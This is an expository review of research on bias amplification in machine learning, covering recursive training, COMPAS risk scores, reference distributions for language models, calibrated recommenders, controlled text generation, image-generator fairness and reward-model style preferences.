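In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They then trained it five more times on biographies that it had written itself, apart from the first few words, which came from a human author. A score summarising the gaps between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The researchers conclude that unfairness grows before a model's other abilities decline. The first round supports this, since the score rose to 15.8 while results on a general knowledge test barely changed, but by the fifth round the test result had dropped from 42% to 32%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies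 after seeing three human examples, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5 as the model became worse at recognising occupations.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less growth. They gave models a trait, such as a mystical tone or a cynical view of human nature, and trained each new model on text from the one before. With documents as training data, the trait became substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. The researchers planted these traits, so the result may not carry over to correlations that a model learns from millions of ordinary examples.

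A feedback loop may also pull a bias towards a level set by the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used a small model's output as its next prompt, without retraining it. Over three generations, one measure of gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first prompts had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The two figures were still far apart at the end, and three generations are too few to establish a stable level. A simpler measure, based on pronouns and occupations, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 with the low-bias prompts and hardly changed with the high-bias ones.

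Overfitting as a remedy has less support than the theory behind it. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of US political news. Neither overfitting nor two methods of retaining earlier data stopped the political bias from growing, even when text quality did not decline.

The theorem also assumes that people keep labelling as they always have. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If human labels shift with the model's, the m new examples no longer bring the dataset back to the original rate. People may also let the model make their choices entirely. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model, that retraining an AI assistant on choices it has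 shaped makes its outputs increasingly concentrated.

### Unjust data and zero amplification

Matching the training distribution preserves any injustice in the training data. Suppose a bank used to approve loans for 60% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants, and discrimination accounts for the difference. A model with zero amplification must still approve 60% of men and 40% of women. Hall and colleagues make the general point that if the advantaged group received the preferred outcome more often in the training data, zero amplification requires that it continue to do so, which rules out demographic parity.

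Wang and Russakovsky found a real case in the COMPAS risk scores. They compared two racial groups at a range of thresholds for "high risk". Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold. But at all realistic thresholds there was a large gap in false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had classed as high risk. (The amplification that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai calculated was in their own model, not in COMPAS.)

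An invented example shows how the two results fit together:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Classed as high risk | 50 | 30 |
| High risk and rearrested | 33 | 20 |
| High risk but not rearrested | 17 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 17 of 50 (34%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

In each group, the model labels exactly as many people "high risk" as the police later rearrested, so amplification is zero. The label is also about equally reliable in both groups, at 66% and 67%. Yet among people who were not rearrested, those in group A were more than twice as likely to be labeled "high risk" as those in the other group.

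Wang and Russakovsky argue that the training rate is a poor target for such predictions because arrest records are biased and the outcome does not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. Two defendants with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend, whereas two identical photographs have the same correct label. Help with housing or treatment could also change whether a defendant reoffends, but a model that reproduces past rates treats that risk as fixed.

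### One model, four references

Sometimes there is no correct label at all. Many words could fill the blank in "The ___ went on a walk", so a measure of amplification needs a reference from somewhere else. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences that paired occupations with pronouns. They kept its outputs the same and changed only the reference:

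| Reference | Amplification from occupation to pronoun | Amplification from pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

When the model chose a pronoun for an occupation, it amplified bias by 13.7 points relative to equal shares of "he" and "she", but reduced it by 12.5 points relative to the labour statistics. Of the four baselines, English Wikipedia is the closest to a training rate because it was part of the model's training data. Relative to Wikipedia, amplification was small and uncertain.

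Wang and Russakovsky found that the model favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the skew in some occupations and weakened it in others. These effects largely cancelled out in the average, so the negative figure does not show that the model is unbiased.

### Choosing a target

In photograph labelling, the right target is the true rate of each label among the images the model will receive. Any other target forces the model to label some people falsely. A developer can measure this rate by checking a sample of those images.

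When a model writes text, creates pictures or distributes opportunities, measurement alone cannot determine what distribution it should match. Matching real-world statistics is not a neutral choice, since labour statistics, for example, also record the results of past discrimination in hiring. Training data can also misrepresent the real world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that they show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. A model that matched these images would reproduce this false age gap.

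Some label rates in the training data are undesirable even when they are accurate. In Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment, 23% of the original texts were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' outputs were. By their measure, this drop is a departure from the data, and eliminating it would mean generating more toxic text.

A developer can also set a limit in only one direction. For cooking, RBA normally requires men to make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks. Keeping only the lower limit would prevent the model from exaggerating the link between women and cooking, but let it weaken the link. This would suit generated pictures better than photograph labelling, where predicting too many men is also a mistake.

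Wang and Russakovsky call the choice of reference "value-laden" and say that it depends on the application and the cultural context. The developer of a general-purpose model often knows neither. The organisation that uses the model knows more and usually has to answer for its decisions, so it has a better claim to set the target. It should consult the people whom the model will label or rank, because a bad choice would harm them. Whoever decides should publish the target and the reasons for it, because a report of "zero bias amplification" could otherwise refer to any row of the FitBERT table.

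### When the population changes

The training rate can be the wrong target even for photographs with clear labels, because the people in new photographs may differ from those in the training data. Suppose a restaurant trade magazine uses a model trained on cooking images in which 67% of the people are women. A batch of 100 photographs from professional kitchens shows 25 women and 75 men. The model labels all the women correctly and mistakes five men for women, so it predicts 30 women with 95% accuracy overall.

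| | Labelled "woman" | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 25 | 100 |
| Model without correction | 30 | 95 |
| After correction to at least 62% women | 62 | 63 |

The model overstates the share of women by 5 points, but it appears to understate it by 37 when compared with the training rate. RBA's constraint requires at least 62 women. If every photograph keeps the label "cooking", RBA must relabel 32 more men as women, which raises the overstatement from 5 to 37 points and lowers accuracy from 95% to 63%.

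A developer cannot detect the problem from the model's predictions alone. A predicted share of 30% could mean that the new photographs show fewer women or that the model fails to recognise them. The procedure by Saerens and colleagues for estimating new label frequencies has the same weakness. The developer therefore needs true labels for a random sample of the new photographs. With 400 labelled photographs, the estimated share of women would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true share, which is close enough to show that a target of 67% is wrong. The developer also needs a new sample whenever the source of the photographs changes.

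### Should the model predict gender at all?

RBA corrects a model's gender labels, but it may be better not to produce them, since a photograph shows only how a person appears to others. Wang and Russakovsky argue that predicting sensitive attributes makes sense in very few situations, and they urge developers to avoid automatic gender recognition.

If a model outputs "person cooking" instead of "woman cooking", it predicts no gender, so it can't amplify bias from task to group. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that captions in some applications could likewise use "person" in place of "man" and "woman". For a search engine that only needs to find pictures of cooking, this is simpler than correcting label rates.

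However, gender can still influence the remaining labels. Suppose a model recognises cooking in 90 of 100 photographs of women cooking, but in only 70 of 100 photographs of men cooking. It misses three times as many men as women, even though its output doesn't include gender. A developer without group labels would see only that the model found 160 of the 200 cooks.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore defend the use of group labels for measurement, ideally self-reported ones. This does not require a model that predicts gender. In their tests on celebrity faces, they used the dataset's gender labels to measure amplification but did not train the networks to predict them. A modest test set can detect a large gap. With 100 photographs per group, the 20-point difference in the cooking example would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

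Some analyses are harder without predicting gender. Hall and colleagues found that amplification depends on how easy it is for a model to recognise the group compared with doing the task. They point out that measuring this may require training a model to predict the sensitive attribute, which developers may want to avoid. A developer who stops predicting gender also can't use RBA, and must reduce any remaining bias in other ways, such as using a labelled test set to choose training settings.

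## Does the approach carry over to recommendations, generated text and generated images?

A photograph of a cook has a correct gender label, but a generator given the prompt "a photo of a cook" can correctly show a woman or a man, so a skew appears only across many pictures. Generators also usually handle one request at a time, so there is no test set whose labels RBA could adjust together. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, point out that a target for a whole population of outputs generally cannot be turned into a score for a single output. For example, if 33% of the pictures should show men, one picture of a man is neither right nor wrong. A developer must therefore build the target into the model through further training, or into the procedure that draws outputs from it.

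Generation is easier than labelling in one respect. Generators usually draw their outputs at random, so they need not add the amplification that comes from always picking the most probable one. Random drawing worked poorly for labelling photographs because it overrode labels the model had predicted with high confidence, but this problem does not arise when a prompt has many acceptable answers.

### Recommendations in proportion to past interests

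A recommender system falls between the two cases because each output is a list, which can have proportions of its own. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) considers a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the system has data only on these proportions, it predicts the genre of the viewer's next film most accurately by always recommending romance, which is right 70% of the time. Drawing genres at random in the same proportions would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

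Knowing more about individual films may not bring any action films into the recommendations. Steck estimates from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth most popular. The viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. The viewer is therefore more likely to choose the tenth romance film than the most popular action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action films.

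Steck's remedy reorders the system's suggestions to find the list I that maximises

(1 − λ) × s(I) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here s(I) is the sum of the system's scores for the films in the list, p is the share of each genre in the viewer's history, and q is its share in the list. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much predicted relevance the system gives up for better proportions. Steck mixes 1% of p into q so that a missing genre does not make the divergence infinite. For the viewer in the example, lists of ten films have these divergences:

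| Romance films | Action films | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |

Steck's formula penalizes a list far more for leaving out the smaller interest than for being one film off, and slightly more for having one action film too few than one too many. The KL divergence in this formula measures the list's distance from the target, whereas in posterior regularization it measures how far a correction moves from the model. The scores keep the list close to the model's preferences. The formula also has no margin, so how closely the list approaches the target depends on λ.

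Checking every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the film that improves the total most. Steck tested it on about 10 million viewings by 140,000 MovieLens users. Recall in the table is the share of a user's held-out viewings that appeared in the list:

| λ | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 50 | Recall, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
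| 0 | 0.677 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.464 |
| 0.2 | 0.465 | 0.209 | 0.171 | 0.464 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.199 | 0.141 | 0.464 |
| 0.9 | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.061 | 0.460 |
| 0.99 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.417 |

As with relabelling cooks, small corrections did little harm, but large ones did more. At λ = 0.5, the divergence of the top ten fell by 60% and recall by only 5%, but at λ = 0.99 recall fell by more than half. A list of 50 has room for minor interests without displacing many likely choices, so its recall barely changed until λ was very high.

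Recall on old data doesn't measure whether people would have watched the films that the correction added. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers on calibrated recommendation and found that 88% relied on such offline tests. The only field test matched the popularity of recommended items to each user's habits, and it promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test, which calibrated popularity rather than genre.

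The viewer's history is also a debatable target. If someone has watched only romance, a calibrated list contains only romance. Steck suggests mixing the history with a broader distribution, such as the average over all users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration might preserve an existing bias on a site that recommends job candidates to companies.

### Reweighting everything a language model could write

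A language model that writes one text per request has no list to rearrange, so the target must apply to the probabilities of all the texts it could write. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start with a model that gives each possible text x a probability a(x). They define a feature φ(x) that is 1 if the text has some property, such as being about a woman, and 0 if it does not. They then look for the distribution p that gives φ the desired average and has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The solution has the same exponential form as posterior regularization:

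p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ × φ(x))

A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% means raising the odds from 0.074 / 0.926 to 1, so exp(λ) must be about 12.5. Each biography of a woman then becomes about 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man. Any two biographies of women keep their relative probabilities, so the correction should preserve the quality of the writing.

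GPT-2 cannot apply the formula directly when it writes such a biography, because it chooses one word at a time and the factor of 12.5 applies to a finished text. For a photograph, posterior regularization only has to rescale the probabilities of the possible labels. To generate text, Khalifa and colleagues trained a second model to imitate p. They drew texts from a sampling model and raised the second model's probability of each text x in proportion to a(x) × exp(λ × φ(x)), divided by the sampling model's probability of x. Whenever the second model came closer to p than the sampling model, they used it to draw the next texts.

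| Share of biographies | Original model | Target | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

One experiment set targets for all four professions, and a separate one set a target for gender. The trained model closed about two thirds of the gap for women. (The paper's text gives their final share as 35.6%, its results table as 36.7%.) In a harder test, Khalifa and colleagues required every biography to be about science and half to be about women, but only 74.7% were about science and 28.8% about women. The distribution p meets its targets by definition, apart from small errors in estimating λ, so most of the shortfall must come from the model's imitation of p.

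For one yes-or-no property, a developer could avoid training a model to imitate the target distribution by generating drafts with the original model, then keeping every biography of a woman and a random 1 in 12.5 of the others. On average, half the kept biographies would be of women, and each kept biography would take about seven drafts. The number of drafts rises quickly for rare properties or several targets at once, which makes a trained model more practical.

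Khalifa and colleagues also trained models to maximize the weight of the text they produce, instead of drawing texts in proportion to their weights. One such model, trained to write very positive text, produced the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples. Choosing the most probable label for each ambiguous cook has the same effect on a smaller scale.

### Captions that do not resemble prompts

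Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public training data, looked at first like a clear case of amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the results with 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it. Amplification was

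|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women among the generated and training images. On average it was 12.57 points.

Much of this apparent amplification came from comparing the generated images with training images whose captions differed from the prompts. More than half of the captions stated the person's gender, whereas the prompts never did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the images showing women and 30% of those showing men. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, in 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of those whose captions did not. They also appeared in 10% of the generated images of engineers. That looks like strong amplification compared with all the training images, but like no amplification compared with those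 whose captions, like the prompts, did not mention gender.

| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those without words for gender | 8.66 |
| Only those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompts and without words for gender | 4.35 |
| The same captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The last figure understates the generator's amplification, because a caption that mentions a woman already specifies the gender to draw. For captions without gendered words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

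The 4.35 points that remained after matching varied between prompts, from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, the majority gender changed with the wording, from mostly men in portraits to mostly women "at work". The averages omit occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training images and the generated ones.

These results indicate that the model exaggerates little of what it learned, but its pictures are still skewed. Someone who types "engineer" still sees 10% women, although 25% of the engineers in the training images were women. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which might narrow this gap. Their findings also show that a training rate can be hard to define. In imSitu, every training image of cooking has the same kind of label, so the rate is a simple count. For "engineer"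 it could be 10%, 25% or 40%, depending on which captions a developer counts.

### Steering an image generator

A developer who has chosen a target distribution can train an image generator to match it. The method in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) generates a batch of images from one prompt and uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each shows, say, a woman. It then assigns each image a target gender so that the batch would follow the chosen distribution with as little change as possible. Training adjusts the generator towards those targets. Two other networks compare each new image with the one the original generator makes from the same random starting point, and a penalty discourages unnecessary differences.

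Because a fair generator would produce batches that vary by chance, Shen and colleagues average over random sets of targets instead of requiring exact proportions in every batch. If the goal is an even split in a batch of ten, and the images are ranked by how much they look like a woman, the second image has "woman" as its target in 99% of these sets, but the fifth does in only 62%. The method ignores images whose targets are too uncertain. Like the most efficient way of relabelling cooks, it starts by changing the images closest to the other label.

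Shen and colleagues applied the corpus-level constraint during training instead of on the test set, so the trained generator can produce images one at a time. They reduced gender and racial skews for prompts about occupations. For gender, they achieved a large reduction by training only five artificial "words" placed before the prompt. They also balanced gender and race while targeting 75% young and 25% old people, so the shares need not be equal, but changing the target requires new training.

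Luan and colleagues avoid retraining by changing how the generator draws its images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. Their method adds a small adjustment at each step and chooses the adjustments for a whole batch to minimise

KL(shares in the batch ‖ target shares) + (ρ/2) × total squared size of the adjustments

The second term, weighted by ρ, keeps the images realistic. The images affect one another only through the shares in the batch, much as RBA's images interact only through the counts in its constraints. A developer can change the target at any time, but the method again needs a batch. Luan and colleagues report that, for generators that take no text prompt, it matches the target more closely than the methods they compared it with.

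Both methods match the labels that a classifier assigns, so its mistakes affect the result. If a classifier labelled every woman correctly but labelled 10% of men as women, a batch with half its images labelled as women would actually be only 44% women.

### What do claims about language models compare them with?

Two works from 2026 state that language models amplify bias, both in a looser sense of "amplify" than the 2017 measure. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from such notes and measured the probability the model gave to words like "agitated" and "refused". The audit compared each result with the result for a white man, and then with how often the word appeared in notes about each racial group.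 In 21 of 32 significant results (65.6%), the model's difference was in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes.

This is a reversal, though Soetan calls it amplification. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men. The 2017 measure would count that as negative amplification. This audit would classify a model that doubled a skew in the notes as reflecting its data.

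The numbers are also uncertain. The audit reports a rate based on 32 significant results but lists only 17. Of these, 16 can be checked against the published word frequencies, and 13 go in the opposite direction from the notes, so the general pattern holds. But some of the differences are tiny. "Agitated" appeared 4.6 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.4 times for white patients. All the rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of 4.17, as they would be in a sample of about 2,400 words, so some may be based on a single occurrence. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one between captions and prompts, because the test sentences state the patient's race, which Soetan acknowledges may be rare in the notes, while the word frequencies cover the notes in general.

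The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* makes the broader claim that biases in language models are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". It cites five studies for this but contains no new measurements. The training data and the people who produced it are two different baselines. Two of the five studies compare models with people on psychological tasks, and a third finds that models' judgements of speakers of African American English are more negative than the views people openly state. A fourth concerns image generators, and Seshadri and colleagues note that it used real-world statistics as its baseline.

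The evidence therefore supports the comparison with people better than the comparison with training data. According to the commentary, researchers did nearly all the work it describes without access to the models' training data. A model can also be more biased than the people in an experiment without amplifying any bias, if the text it learned from was more biased than they are. The commentary also mentions research in which models formed biases towards invented groups. Those biases are a concern, but the training data contained no correlation involving those groups that a model could amplify or a developer could restore.

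### Does preference training add amplification?

Most language models get further training after they have learned from text. People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models exaggerate the preferences in their data. They studied five features of style, including jargon, vagueness and the use of lists, but did not study demographic groups.

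In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, and the reward models they tested preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs. Human judges who saw the same pairs preferred structure about as often as the models did. Comparing models and people on the same pairs therefore removed most of the apparent 24-point amplification, much as a more closely matched comparison did for Stable Diffusion.

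Jargon is a more convincing case. People chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, and in the controlled pairs the reward models favoured it much more often than human judges did. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of judges more than half the time.

Forced choice could explain part of even this gap. A reward model scores each response, and a score difference of d means a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a difference of only 0.176. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which response scored higher, so a reward model that had learned exactly this difference would score the response with jargon higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs.

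Training a language model on those scores can amplify a slight preference, even if the reward model learned it accurately. A common method maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score / β), which is again the exponential form. Khalifa and colleagues choose the rate and calculate the multiplier, whereas here the developer chooses β and accepts the resulting rate. With β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.176 multiplies the odds of jargon by 5.8, so a model that used jargon in half of its responses would then use it in 85%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train language models on the scores, so their study does not show how large the effect is in practice.

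They tested a correction that added training pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements for jargon and vagueness. For structure, where the reward models had already matched the human rate, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The added examples push a preference in one direction without a target rate, so they can overcorrect in cases where a method that matched the human rate would have changed nothing.
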